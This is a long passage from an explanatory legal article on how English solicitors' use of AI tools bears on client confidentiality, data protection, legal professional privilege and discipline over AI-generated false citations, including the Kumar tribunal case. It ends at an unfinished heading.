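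Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for prompts and answers on its most capable models, including for business customers. Anthropic wants the records because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that many customers in regulated industries had objected and that law firms were among those that could not adopt the models.

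That headline overstates the change. Anthropic's page, which covers models up to November 2026, still lists 30-day retention as the default and offers zero retention only to eligible customers for a limited time. Anthropic plans to replace this with a system that can keep the monitoring records in cloud storage the customer controls. So a firm could change its data retention just by switching to a newer model from the same provider.

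Whether 30 days is "longer than necessary" depends on whose needs count. The solicitor needs the provider to hold the letter only until it has produced the summary, but the provider has a reason to keep it longer, to look for hackers. The SRA doesn't specify a period. A firm that accepts 30 days should probably record why, and might choose an older model or a zero-retention agreement for its most sensitive cases.

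### Systems that the firm runs itself

A firm can also install a model on its own computers, so that no AI company receives the text. If it rents computers from a cloud company instead, it still has an outside supplier to consider, because the SRA treats storing data with a third party in the cloud as outsourcing. In slides for its 2025 compliance conference, the SRA (2025) cited a mid-sized firm's "sandboxed" drafting tool (one kept separate from other systems) as an example of good practice.

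A firm that runs its own AI system can still leak information between clients. Many AI tools search a firm's past documents. Unless its access is properly limited, such a tool could put one client's confidential settlement figure into a draft for that client's opponent in another case. In *Bolkiah*, which concerned a former client's information inside a large firm, the House of Lords required measures that left no real risk of disclosure. The AI tool should therefore have no more access than the person using it. The firm should test this with fictional files, because the Law Society advises against testing with personal or confidential client data.

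### Data protection law

Most client files contain personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) therefore applies alongside the SRA's rules. It places the main responsibility on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is normally the law firm. An AI provider that handles the data only on the firm's behalf is a "processor", and the firm must have a written contract with it covering instructions, security, confidentiality, subcontractors and deletion.

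OpenAI's business contract is meant to meet this requirement, and Anthropic likewise describes its business customers as controllers and itself as their processor. For personal accounts, by contrast, Google cites its own "legitimate interests" in improving its products as a legal basis for using people's Gemini chats. A company that decides for itself to use data this way is a controller, so a solicitor with a personal account has no processor contract to rely on.

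A firm that signs OpenAI's version of the contract promises that it has given all the notices and obtained all the consents that data protection law requires. If it has told its clients nothing, it could be breaking that promise as well as its duty to those clients. The contract also states that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" unless a user includes it unexpectedly. This is probably standard wording rather than a ban, but it suits legal work badly because asylum and personal injury files are full of information about health, religion or ethnic origin, to which the UK GDPR gives extra protection. A firm that expects to upload such material should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the contract covers it.

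A firm should also check where client data is stored and processed. Eligible Enterprise customers can have OpenAI store their data in the UK, but they can choose only the United States or Europe as the region where the model runs. A document stored in the UK may therefore leave the country when someone asks a question about it. That can be lawful, and OpenAI's contract includes the standard clauses for sending UK data abroad, but a firm should not tell clients that their data never leaves the UK.

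The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can investigate an incident separately from the SRA. A firm that discovers a breach of personal data must report it to the ICO, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In the notice, the SRA links to the ICO's work on AI but does not explain what the ICO expects. The SRA's confidentiality guidance expressly leaves out specific advice on data protection, so a firm that meets the SRA's expectations may still fall short of the ICO's.

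### In-house solicitors

An in-house solicitor's client is normally their employer, which can agree to the use of its own information. The employer also usually chooses the AI tool and negotiates the contract, sometimes with engineers or salespeople in mind. The SRA warns in-house solicitors that such tools may not suit legal work. For example, a company's chatbot might be able to search everything its employees upload. If a solicitor used it to draft advice on planned redundancies, a manager facing redundancy might find the draft by asking it about next year's budget.

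The SRA mentions a conflict between the employer's interest in spreading AI and the solicitor's own duties. This could easily arise at a company that sells AI software and wants its lawyers to set an example. The relevant standard seems to be the Principle on independence, which the SRA left out of the notice's list. The SRA does not say what a solicitor should do if the employer insists, but the Code binds solicitors personally, so a manager's instruction is unlikely to excuse a breach.

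### One witness statement, three uses

Suppose a solicitor acts for a nurse who says her hospital dismissed her for reporting that a surgeon was drunk at work. Her 15-page witness statement describes her depression.

The solicitor could ask a free chatbot what an employee must prove to show that she was dismissed for whistleblowing. Any employment lawyer might ask this, and it reveals nothing about the nurse, so confidentiality is not a problem, but the answer may still be inaccurate.

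Pasting the full statement into the same chatbot would almost certainly breach paragraph 6.3 unless the nurse had clearly agreed to it, and even with her consent the safeguards would be missing. The statement also contains a serious allegation against the surgeon, who has not consented. ChatGPT's temporary chat mode would keep the text out of training, but OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days, and the firm would still have no processor contract.

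The firm can probably upload the statement to a system under a suitable business contract. It should first check the training and retention settings, limit access to the people working on the case, and tell the nurse in its terms that it uses outside AI providers. It could also remove the passages about her depression if the task doesn't need them. If the information leaked anyway, these precautions would help the firm explain itself to the SRA. They might not be a complete answer, though, because the duty under *Bolkiah* is to keep the information confidential.

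The difficult cases lie between the general question and the full statement. A solicitor might remove every name but tell the free chatbot that the client is a nurse at the only hospital on a particular island, dismissed in March after reporting a surgeon. Many islanders could identify her. The SRA's notice doesn't mention anonymisation, so it gives no test for how much detail a solicitor must remove. The ICO's usual test is whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with access to public sources but no specialist skills, could work out who the data is about.

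That test is useful but too narrow for solicitors, because paragraph 6.3 protects a client's "affairs", not just their identity, and covers companies as well as people. A question about a supermarket's secret plan to buy a rival may reveal the deal without containing any personal data. Several questions that are harmless individually can also reveal a client's affairs when combined. They may sit in one account under the solicitor's name, and anyone who knows which clients the solicitor acts for could connect them.

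A cautious solicitor would therefore ask a public chatbot only questions that could have come from any client, and keep everything else for a contracted system. More detailed guidance may follow. The SRA promised "Client Data guidance" in its 2025 slides, but listed none among the resources at the end of the notice.

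## Can using an AI tool destroy legal professional privilege?

In a civil case, each side must normally show the other the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own case. The main exception is legal professional privilege, which lets a client withhold certain confidential communications made for legal advice or litigation, such as a solicitor's letter saying the claim is weak and the client should settle for £40,000. If pasting that letter into a chatbot destroyed the privilege, the other side could demand to see it.

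Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026) describes the two kinds of privilege in English law. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to give or receive legal advice, whether or not anyone is planning to sue. Litigation privilege also covers communications with other people, such as an expert witness. It applies only if litigation has begun or is reasonably in prospect and the dominant purpose of the communication is to obtain information or advice for that litigation.

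Both kinds of privilege depend on confidentiality, but they cover much less than a solicitor's duty to keep a client's affairs confidential. A client's bank statements, for example, are confidential, but they do not become privileged just because a solicitor has copies.

Clients can lose privilege in two ways. They can waive it by giving up the right to withhold a document, for instance by relying on the document in court. They can also lose it if the document's contents become so widely known that they are no longer confidential, even if the client never agreed to this. Lawyers often call both "waiver", which causes some of the confusion about AI.

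### Paragraph 21 and the SRA's version of it

Mohammed, the immigration adviser who cited the invented *Horleston* case, told the Upper Tribunal that he had used ChatGPT for other work too. He had pasted in draft emails explaining Home Office decisions to clients to improve the wording, and had uploaded the decision letters for summaries. He said he now realised this was a data breach.

This prompted the Upper Tribunal to say, in paragraph 21 of its decision, that putting such letters into ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and "waive[s] legal privilege". The judges repeated this in their closing summary, this time about confidential documents generally.

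In the notice, the SRA quotes paragraph 21 but stops just before the words about confidentiality and privilege. It then says in its own words that privilege "may be permanently waived and unable to be recovered". This is more cautious than the tribunal's unqualified statement because it says "may", but the tribunal did not say that the waiver was permanent. The SRA later warns of "irreparable consequences".

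Mohammed's documents were poor examples of privileged material. The Home Office letters were never privileged, because the client's opponent had written them. His draft emails may have been privileged, but he wrote them as an immigration adviser, and legal advice privilege generally covers only advice from lawyers. The tribunal did not have to decide this, since nobody was asking to see the documents.

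In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, Fields, a barrister who builds his own AI tools, gives the fullest criticism of paragraph 21. He points out that no party argued the issue and that the judges heard no evidence about how the technology works. He calls an unargued remark of this kind "the most fragile kind of dictum there is". Paragraph 21 does not bind the High Court, although Osborne Clarke expects judges to find it highly persuasive. Unlike Fields, Hill Dickinson considers in *One wrong click* that the tribunal's conclusion "leaves little room for doubt".

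### Is a chatbot the public domain?

The tribunal was wrong to call ChatGPT "open source". Peter Lee, a partner at Simmons & Simmons, suggested in the Law Society Gazette that readers take the term to mean public or consumer tools. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* makes the same correction. The mistake could mislead a firm, because an open-source model run on the firm's own computers may be its most private option.

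The more important question is whether text that a solicitor sends to OpenAI is public. At a City of London Law Society event in April 2026, Colin Passmore KC said that an ordinary person may not be able to find material put into a public AI system, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI, privilege and the courts*. He compared such material to privileged documents that hackers have put online but that are hard to reach in practice.

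The main speaker at the event was Sir Colin Birss, then Chancellor of the High Court and now Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. In his speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), he quoted the tribunal's summary and said there "may be more to be said" about what happens to information in these systems, but that "on any view one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved". A speech has no legal force, but his doubt about the facts suggests senior judges may not treat the matter as settled.

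Under the official AI guidance for judges, they should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". This is a sensible precaution, but it does not establish that typing something into a chatbot actually publishes it. DLA Piper (2026) nevertheless expects judges to start from the position that it does. It also describes the loss of privilege as a matter of fact and degree, so pasting in a whole letter of advice is riskier than mentioning that the letter exists.

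Osborne Clarke describes two approaches the High Court could take. The court could hold that giving a document to an AI company, unlike publishing it on the internet, does not automatically end its confidentiality. Or it could borrow a stricter rule from patent law, under which an invention becomes public once even one person who is free to use the information receives it, which excludes anyone told in confidence. Under that rule, a consumer account whose provider may train its models on the document would probably destroy confidentiality, while a business account with strict terms would not. The outcome is less clear for users who have switched training off, and Osborne Clarke thinks the courts might prefer a simple rule that ignores individual settings.

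Fields also thinks the provider's terms should decide the matter. He rejects a popular argument that uploading discloses nothing because the model converts text into lists of numbers that nobody can read. Researchers at Cornell University have reconstructed names, dates and financial details from such numbers. In some of their tests, over 80% of the reconstructed documents leaked information from the original. A simpler answer is that providers store the chats themselves. Fields misses this when he writes that the system does not hold the original text.

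The tribunal contrasted ChatGPT with Microsoft Copilot, which it called a "closed source" tool without these risks. Fields thinks the tribunal was "right by accident", because a solicitor who uses Copilot still sends the firm's documents outside the firm. In his view, the protection comes from the promises Microsoft makes in its business contract.

Fields's practical test is whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data. This is easy to apply but probably too strict. OpenAI's reviewers may read flagged chats from some business accounts, and a translator reads every word of a document a solicitor sends. Fields accepts that processing under "binding confidentiality" is not disclosure. A more accurate test would be whether everyone who may see the document has a duty to keep it confidential and may use it only for the client's work.

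Under an existing rule on disclosure for a limited purpose, a client can sometimes show a privileged document to one outsider, such as a regulator, and still withhold it from everyone else. CMS's *Generative AI, LLMs and AI notetakers* casts doubt on whether this rule helps users of consumer AI. Providers' terms often allow them to keep and reuse the text, and users do not know exactly who will receive it, so it is hard to call the disclosure limited.

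### Can a solicitor's mistake give up the client's right?

Privilege belongs to the client, not the solicitor. The High Court applied this principle on 21 September 2026, five weeks after the notice, when it ruled that the SRA cannot require a law firm to produce privileged documents unless the client has waived privilege (Legal Futures' *High Court*, 2026).

It would therefore be strange if a trainee could waive a client's privilege by asking a chatbot to shorten a letter. Solicitors can waive privilege for clients when they run a case, for example by including a privileged letter in the evidence. The court and the opponent can then reasonably assume that the client agreed. Nobody could assume that when a trainee pastes a letter into ChatGPT, because the client probably doesn't know about it and the opponent receives nothing.

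It is therefore doubtful that privilege is "permanently waived" by a solicitor's mistake. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, even an opponent who has been shown a privileged document by accident may use it only with the court's permission. Courts are more likely to refuse permission if the mistake was obvious. The client's position should be stronger if the opponent has never seen the letter and knows only that a copy went to OpenAI.

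A client who did nothing wrong can still lose confidentiality. If a solicitor's error put the letter where anyone could read it, a judge could not make it secret again. The SRA's warning makes most sense if it refers to this risk, but the SRA would need to show that the information had become public. The tribunal only assumed that it had.

### The case for caution

Anyone who relies on these arguments puts the client's privilege at risk. No English court seems to have ruled on the point since the tribunal's decision, and a judge could follow paragraph 21. Privilege is worth far more to the client than the few minutes saved by using the chatbot. Hogan Lovells accepts that Passmore's point about findability may be technically interesting, but says it is "not a risk-management strategy".

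Besides the provider's own use of the text, a court order could expose it. In a copyright case in New York, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details redacted, as DLA Piper (2026) noted in a later article. Most of the people who wrote them had no part in the dispute. The court also held that AI users "do not have substantial privacy interests" in their conversations. Even with names redacted, a conversation may still reveal who a client is.

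Gatehouse Chambers questions whether a client would suffer any loss, because the data would presumably sit on a server and interest nobody with access to it. That is probably true of most leaks, but if a court held that a letter was no longer privileged, the opponent would be very interested in it and the client might have to settle for less.

The opponent would first have to find out about the chat. CMS expects parties to ask for each other's prompts and for details of the AI tools they used. Passmore fears a flood of such applications and wants courts to require a special reason before ordering disclosure. Hogan Lovells thinks the usual questions about purpose and confidentiality should come first. Until the courts settle this, even a client who keeps their privilege may have to pay lawyers to argue about it.

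### What American courts decided in 2026

The best-known ruling is *United States v Heppner*, which Judge Rakoff decided in New York in February 2026. Heppner faced fraud charges. Federal agents searched his home and seized documents, including 31 that recorded his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He argued that those 31 were privileged because his use of Claude related to his dealings with his lawyers.

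Rakoff rejected this for three reasons, according to Osborne Clarke:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so there was no relationship between lawyer and client.
- Heppner had used it on his own initiative, not because his lawyers told him to, and Claude warns users that it cannot give legal advice.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to others, including government regulators.

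Heppner's claim also failed under the American "work product" doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because neither his lawyers nor anyone acting for them had prepared the documents.

Other courts have ruled more favourably for users. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a case in which a plaintiff refused to hand over ChatGPT conversations. Judge Dorfman read them privately and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily gives up work product protection. He agreed with two federal decisions, *Warner v Gilbarco* and *Morgan v V2X*, and declined to follow a third. Under the approach in *Warner* and *Morgan*, a party loses the protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it much more likely an adversary will get it. Giving material to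 an AI company usually does neither.

A New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, also upheld protection when a party to a private lawsuit demanded a user's ChatGPT records by subpoena. She quashed the subpoena and held that the records were protected legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). In a 2024 case, *Tremblay v OpenAI*, a judge found that lawyers' own ChatGPT prompts could be protected because they revealed how the lawyers were thinking, according to Freshfields.

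None of these rulings binds an English court, and the differences between the two systems could help or hurt an English client. English litigation privilege is generally understood to require confidentiality, so the Texas and Michigan decisions would help that client less than they first appear to. But *Heppner* might have been decided differently in England. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain in Mondaq's *client chats with generative AI tool Claude are not privileged* that litigation privilege depends on why someone created the material. A defendant preparing for trial might meet that test without any instruction from a lawyer. He would still have to deal with Rakoff's third reason, the one closest to paragraph 21.

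*Heppner* also differs from the tribunal's example because, according to Chambers and Partners' *When your AI becomes a witness against you*, privilege never arose in Heppner's conversations, while in the tribunal's example it existed and was then lost. *Heppner* is therefore weak support for the idea that pasting an already privileged letter into a chatbot makes the original letter available to an opponent.

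### When a solicitor uses AI

A solicitor who uses a secure AI system to prepare advice is in the safest position. Birss found it "hard to see" how this could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always consulted textbooks and other sources. English courts generally protect a lawyer's drafts and working papers, even if the client never sees them. Osborne Clarke thinks this may cover prompts and answers in a closed system, but warns that some cases protect working papers only if they would reveal the advice. Under those cases, a prompt asking for the time limit for a negligence claim might reveal too little to be protected.

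Some AI notetakers automatically send a transcript to everyone on the invitation, including people who did not attend. If a solicitor invites a surveyor to the first ten minutes of a meeting and then discusses settlement with the client alone, the surveyor could receive the whole transcript. Privilege might survive if the surveyor has to keep the discussion confidential, but it would be easier to check the notetaker's settings before the meeting.

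### When clients use AI on their own

Birss tested the public version of ChatGPT by asking whether he could sue a builder who had broken his window. The reply covered negligence, contract and the small claims procedure, and ended with a request for more details. He observed that the same exchange with a lawyer would be privileged. The exchange with ChatGPT almost certainly is not, because in *Prudential* (2013) the Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege even to accountants advising on tax law. The chat is probably also a "document" under the court rules, so the builder could ask to see it if the dispute went to court.

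The homeowner might still claim litigation privilege if a lawsuit was reasonably in prospect and the chat was confidential. A recent High Court decision, *Aabar v Glencore*, may help with notes written before a first meeting with a solicitor. It held that legal advice privilege covers a client's internal documents if their dominant purpose is to seek legal advice (Copeman, 2026, *High Court finds legal advice privilege is not limited to lawyer-client communications*). *Aabar* was not about AI, but by the same reasoning a client who uses a private tool to organise facts for a solicitor could have a better claim to privilege than one who asks the tool for the legal answer. In a company, only people authorised to seek legal advice for it count as the client, so a chat by a manager without that authority may get no protection.

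Clients can also endanger the privilege in advice they already have. A client who pastes a solicitor's letter into a free chatbot for a second opinion cannot argue that the disclosure was an unauthorised mistake, because the client is the person entitled to waive privilege. The client could still argue that the disclosure was for a limited purpose. The SRA does not tell solicitors to warn clients about this, but a firm could easily add a sentence to its first letter.

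### When a lawyer tells the client to use AI

The court in *Heppner* left open whether the result would have changed if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. In England, such an instruction would mainly help to prove the document's purpose. According to Osborne Clarke, the intention that matters for litigation privilege is that of the person who had the document created. If a solicitor emails a client asking them to use the firm's secure tool to write a timeline for a claim, the email would be good evidence that the timeline was for the litigation. If no claim is in prospect, the client could try to rely on *Aabar* instead.

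The solicitor's instruction does not make an unsuitable tool confidential. A client who follows it using a personal account on a free chatbot faces the same argument about the provider's terms as Heppner did, and the solicitor would have to explain why they gave the instruction. The solicitor should therefore specify the tool and the account, and tell the client not to copy the results elsewhere.

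## What happens to lawyers who file false AI material?

A lawyer who files a false citation can face action from the court, the client and the SRA over the same mistake. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said a court can criticise the lawyer publicly, make them pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer them to the police. A client who has lost money can sue for negligence. The SRA can investigate and may take the case to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (SDT).

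| Consequence | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism in a judgment | The judge | No fixed test |
| Wasted costs order | The judge | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct that caused unnecessary costs; the order must also be fair |
| Referral to the SRA | The judge | A possible breach of professional duties |
| Contempt of court | A judge, in separate proceedings | Knowledge that the material was false, or no honest belief that it was true |
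| Damages for negligence | A civil court, if the client sues | Incompetent work that caused the client a loss |
| Rebuke or limited fine | The SRA | A serious breach of its rules |
| Larger fine, suspension or striking off | The SDT | Conduct that competent and reputable solicitors would consider serious enough to be professional misconduct |

### Criticism, costs and referral

In April 2026, Judge Grimshaw followed *Ayinde* and decided that public criticism alone was not enough for AML Legal, whose appeal documents had cited real cases for points those cases did not support. The firm's consultant solicitor, Mahmood Hussain, asked the judge not to make a referral, saying everyone had learned from the mistake. Grimshaw accepted that Hussain was genuinely sorry and did not put the case at the higher end of seriousness, but he still referred both Hussain and the firm's director to the SRA. It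 was enough that there "may well have been a breach", so he did not have to find that they had broken a rule. He also had his judgment transcribed at public expense and published, so that there would be a record if the firm or either solicitor did anything similar again.

A wasted costs order has a stricter test, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994). The judge asks whether the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, whether this caused another party unnecessary costs, and whether it is fair to make the lawyer pay. Because negligence is enough, a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot can still be liable.

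Wasted costs orders are often small because they cover only the extra costs. If an opponent's barrister charges £200 an hour and spends three hours looking for cases that do not exist, that part of the bill is £600. Forey and the law centre in *Ayinde* each had to pay £2,000. In AML Legal's case, Grimshaw thought the errors had little effect on the litigation apart from taking up court time, which a wasted costs order does not cover.

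### Why contempt is rare

Contempt of court carries a sentence of up to two years in prison. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The test of knowledge or belief comes from older cases about deceiving a court, including one in which someone disguised an unenforceable gambling debt as an ordinary unpaid account.

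A court that thinks someone may have committed contempt must consider the matter even if neither side asks it to. It first asks whether there may have been a contempt, and then whether proceedings are worthwhile. In Forey's case, the High Court found that there may have been a contempt but that proceedings were not worthwhile. It took account of how junior she was, and warned that its decision was not a precedent.

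Before the AML Legal hearing, Grimshaw told both solicitors to consider taking legal advice and reminded them of their right not to incriminate themselves. He then found too little evidence that they had known the material was false, so the case was unlikely to pass even the first stage. He also said proceedings would be disproportionate because all the cited cases seemed to exist, both solicitors had apologised and given a coherent explanation, and they would face public criticism and an SRA referral anyway.

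One difficulty with his reasoning is that he attributed the errors to "a reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy", but elsewhere described the solicitors as probably negligent. The difference matters because negligence is not contempt, but recklessness may be, since a lawyer who does not care whether a case is real arguably has no honest belief that it is. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases and files their citations unchecked is closer to contempt than one who does not know this. Ignorance can therefore help a lawyer accused of contempt, even though it counts against them with the SRA.

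In the worst cases, a lawyer could also be prosecuted for perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence requires an intention to interfere with justice, so a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot has not committed it.

### When the client sues

A client who sues for negligence must show that a reasonably competent solicitor would have done better, and that the mistake caused a loss. The first should be fairly easy to show if the solicitor never looked up the cases, but the second may be much harder.

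If invented citations lead a court to strike out a £50,000 claim that had a 60% chance of success, the client could claim about £30,000 for the lost chance. A client whose claim was hopeless has lost little or nothing. AML Legal's client won part of her appeal after a barrister wrote a new argument, so her loss may be no more than some extra legal fees.

The opposing party usually can't sue the solicitor for negligence, because the solicitor's duty of care is to their own client. Its remedy is a wasted costs order, which makes the solicitor pay legal costs caused by their conduct. Law firms must have insurance, which normally covers damages for negligence but not a regulator's fine.

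### Dentons and the seriousness test

The SRA first assesses whether a report alleges professional misconduct or a serious breach of its rules. If it later finds a breach, it can often deal with the matter itself. In 2022, the government raised the SRA's usual limit on fines from £2,000 to £25,000. The SRA takes a case to the SDT if there is a realistic prospect of proving it, the likely penalty is beyond the SRA's own powers, and doing so is in the public interest. It also takes a few other cases there because they suit a tribunal hearing, such as a serious failure by a firm that harmed its clients. The SDT decides on the balance of probabilities, a much lower standard of proof than for contempt.

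Until April 2026, it was unclear whether a minor breach of the SRA's rules could amount to misconduct. The Court of Appeal considered this question in a case about Dentons, a large international law firm. Dentons had acted in 38 matters for the chairman of a foreign bank and his businesses without properly establishing where his wealth came from, which money laundering law required it to do. The SDT found that the firm had broken that law but dismissed the professional charges because it did not consider the breach "serious, culpable and reprehensible". The High Court disagreed because the SRA's rules required firms to comply with their legal obligations and Dentons had not.

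In *Dentons UK and Middle East LLP v Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd* (2026), Bean, Baker and Zacaroli rejected both approaches. When they questioned the SRA's barrister, he accepted that its interpretation would require the SDT to find a breach if the SRA brought a case against a law firm whose office lacked the right firefighting equipment. The judges thought this went much too far, given the stigma of a misconduct finding. They held that conduct must be serious to breach the SRA's Principles or the mandatory parts of its Code. The SDT should ask whether competent and reputable solicitors would consider it serious enough to be professional misconduct. The judges sent the main charge against Dentons back to a new panel to apply that test.

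The case concerned the SRA's 2011 rules, but the SDT has since applied the same test to the current rules. Solicitors who innocently mislead a court still breach the wording of paragraph 1.4, but they therefore no longer depend only on the SRA's discretion, as Reid and Talbot had feared they would.

*Dentons* is unlikely to help a solicitor who checks nothing. The judges drew on an earlier decision, *Wingate*, which held that carelessness breaches the duty to maintain public trust only if it goes beyond mere negligence and amounts to "manifest incompetence". A solicitor who opened eleven of twelve authorities and missed a fault in the last could plausibly argue that this was only negligence, but that would be much harder to argue for a solicitor who opened none.

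### Forty-two reports in a year

The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Some led to investigations that were still open in August. They involve supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations, according to the Law Society Gazette.

This is a very small part of the SRA's work. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it looked at nearly 9,000 misconduct reports of all kinds, according to New Law Journal's *Misconduct reports soar at SRA* (2026). At that rate it would review about 18,000 a year, and 42 is about 0.23% of that. The comparison is approximate because the two periods differ and the total was rising fast, with the six-month figure 58% higher than two years earlier.

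The 42 reports do not show how many solicitors misused AI. Some errors may go unnoticed, and a client who complains about poor advice may not know that a chatbot wrote it. A judge, an opponent and the solicitor may also all report the same incident, and some reports may turn out to be wrong.

The figure is still higher than the published cases would suggest. Lee's tracker had 76 entries in early September, but most involve people without lawyers. Some of the SRA's reports presumably involve problems that rarely appear in a judgment, such as client data entered into a chatbot or an error that a firm found itself. Duplicate reports could also explain some of the difference.

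It is also unclear how many of the 42 became full investigations. The SRA was referring 220 cases of all kinds for investigation each month, about 15% of the reports it reviewed. At that rate, about six of the 42 would have been referred. The real number is probably higher, because some of the AI reports came from judges who had already examined the evidence. Jonathan Peddie, who runs the SRA's investigations, said it had moved resources from elsewhere to cope with the overall increase, but that this "isn't sustainable". AI cases may therefore take a long time.

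### The first tribunal case

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), on 29 July 2026. Kumar was a registered foreign lawyer, meaning he had qualified abroad and was on the SRA's register but was not a solicitor in England and Wales.

The case began with a criminal conviction unrelated to AI. Kumar, an immigration specialist, had employed one of his own clients and paid him cash in hand, although he knew the man had no right to work in the UK. He pleaded guilty and received a community order with 150 hours of unpaid work. In January 2026 the SRA brought him before the SDT because of the conviction.

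Kumar represented himself. In his written defence of 12 March he relied on four cases:

- He gave *SRA v Chan* the wrong year and reference number.
- He gave *SRA v James* the reference number of an intellectual property case.
- He cited *SRA v Day* as requiring the SDT to consider a lawyer's personal circumstances when choosing a penalty. The court in *Day* did not have to consider penalties.
- He cited *Baxendale-Walker v Law Society* for the SRA's duty to act fairly. The SRA does have this duty, but the judges in that case mentioned fairness only in connection with legal costs.

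The SRA's barrister spotted the problems on 8 April. The SRA wrote to Kumar that day, directed him to *Ayinde*, asked for copies of the cases, and asked whether he had used AI. He replied the next day that he had. He apologised, said he had not meant to mislead anyone, and described his stress and poor mental health.

He had used AI to write this email too. It gave another wrong reference for *James*, along with quotations that the SRA could not find in the judgment. It also attributed the quoted word "prosecutor" to *Baxendale-Walker*, where the word does not appear. When the SRA asked about this on 13 April, Kumar admitted the same day that AI had drafted the email and said he lacked the expertise to check its output. He also said he could not supply "professional PDF copies" of the cases, though the SRA's latest request had not specified a format. The SRA suspected that he still had not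 read the cases.

In June the SRA added charges over the defence and the email. It did not accuse him of dishonesty in either set of charges.

### Illness, ignorance and integrity

Kumar admitted the errors but blamed "technological negligence" and serious ill-health. He had suffered from depression and anxiety since 2020, his mother-in-law had died, and he had little money. A doctor had certified him unfit for work from June to November 2026. The SDT found that his medical evidence did not show enough impairment to excuse him from his duties.

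He also argued that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was a foreign lawyer, not a solicitor. He said he was not practising at the time, considered himself a member of the public, and was used to having a supervisor. The SDT rejected these arguments because the SRA regulated him and he had to meet its standards. It also saw no difference in principle between giving false material to a court, a tribunal or a regulator. A solicitor who uses AI to answer a letter from the SRA should therefore check the answer as carefully as a court document.

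The SDT found that Kumar had failed to uphold the administration of justice and public trust, acted without integrity, and misled the tribunal. In *Wingate*, the Court of Appeal described integrity as the higher standards that society expects of professionals. Lawyers can fall short of those standards without being dishonest.

The SDT gave little reasoning for its finding that Kumar lacked integrity. It said it relied on his admissions, but he had admitted the errors while expressly denying a lack of integrity. His main defence was incompetence, and the SDT did not explain why the errors showed a lack of integrity instead. The second email is probably the best explanation, because he trusted the AI tool again after he knew it had misled him. The SDT discussed this only when deciding the penalty.

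The charge of making arguments that were not "properly arguable" succeeded only for *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*, because those cases did not support his points. The SRA's barrister conceded that a wrong reference alone does not make an argument unarguable. The SDT, whose own judgment contains two different reference numbers for *James*, likewise held that typographical errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct.

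### Why the tribunal struck him off

The SDT assessed Kumar's culpability for the AI charges as "very high". It gave "very substantial weight" to his repeating the mistakes after the SRA had pointed them out and explained them. He had also started using AI without considering whether it was reliable, and he kept calling it a "lawful drafting aid", which suggested that he still did not understand what he had done wrong.

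The SDT assessed the harm as high. The SRA's barrister had suggested that Kumar's acting for himself was a mitigating feature. It accepted that this reduced the actual harm, but refused to treat it as mitigation because Kumar stood to benefit from the false material. The SDT also wanted to deter other lawyers and protect the profession's reputation.

Kumar asked for a suspension. The SDT considered the lighter penalties first, then struck him off the register of foreign lawyers. It said it would have done the same for either the conviction or the AI charges alone. The SRA did not ask for its costs because he could not pay them.

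The SDT said that conduct this serious required striking off unless there were exceptional circumstances, and it referred to *SRA v Sharma* and *SRA v James* when it found none. Both cases concerned dishonest solicitors, who are almost always struck off. Nobody had accused Kumar of dishonesty, and the SDT did not explain why a similar test should apply to him. A solicitor in his position could reasonably argue that the starting point should be a lesser sanction.

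### How much Kumar tells other lawyers

The SDT may well take a hard line, as the Law Society Gazette thought the outcome suggested, but *Kumar* is a weak precedent. One SDT panel does not bind another, and this panel said it did not want to restrict later ones. Kumar had no lawyer to challenge the SRA's arguments. The panel said it would have struck him off for the AI charges alone, but the same three people had just found that he exploited a vulnerable worker and kept changing his explanations. A panel that knew only about the citations might have been more lenient.

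Other features of Kumar's case could mean a harsher outcome for the next lawyer. Kumar had no client who could suffer from his errors, and all four cases he cited were real. (The SDT mentions "non-existent cases" in its opening summary, but does not identify one in its detailed findings.) The SDT said there may be a difference in harm and culpability between inventing a case and giving the wrong reference for a real one. A solicitor who files five invented cases for a paying client has arguably done something more serious than Kumar did in his first document.

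Such a solicitor could still avoid Kumar's biggest mistake, which was to give the job back to the AI tool after the SRA had clearly warned him and given him a chance to correct the record. A solicitor who instead read the cases, withdrew the false ones and explained what had happened would have a much better chance of keeping their career. But nobody can yet say whether a typical first offence will lead to a fine, a suspension or only a rebuke, because the SDT has not decided such a case.

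### The lawyers referred earlier

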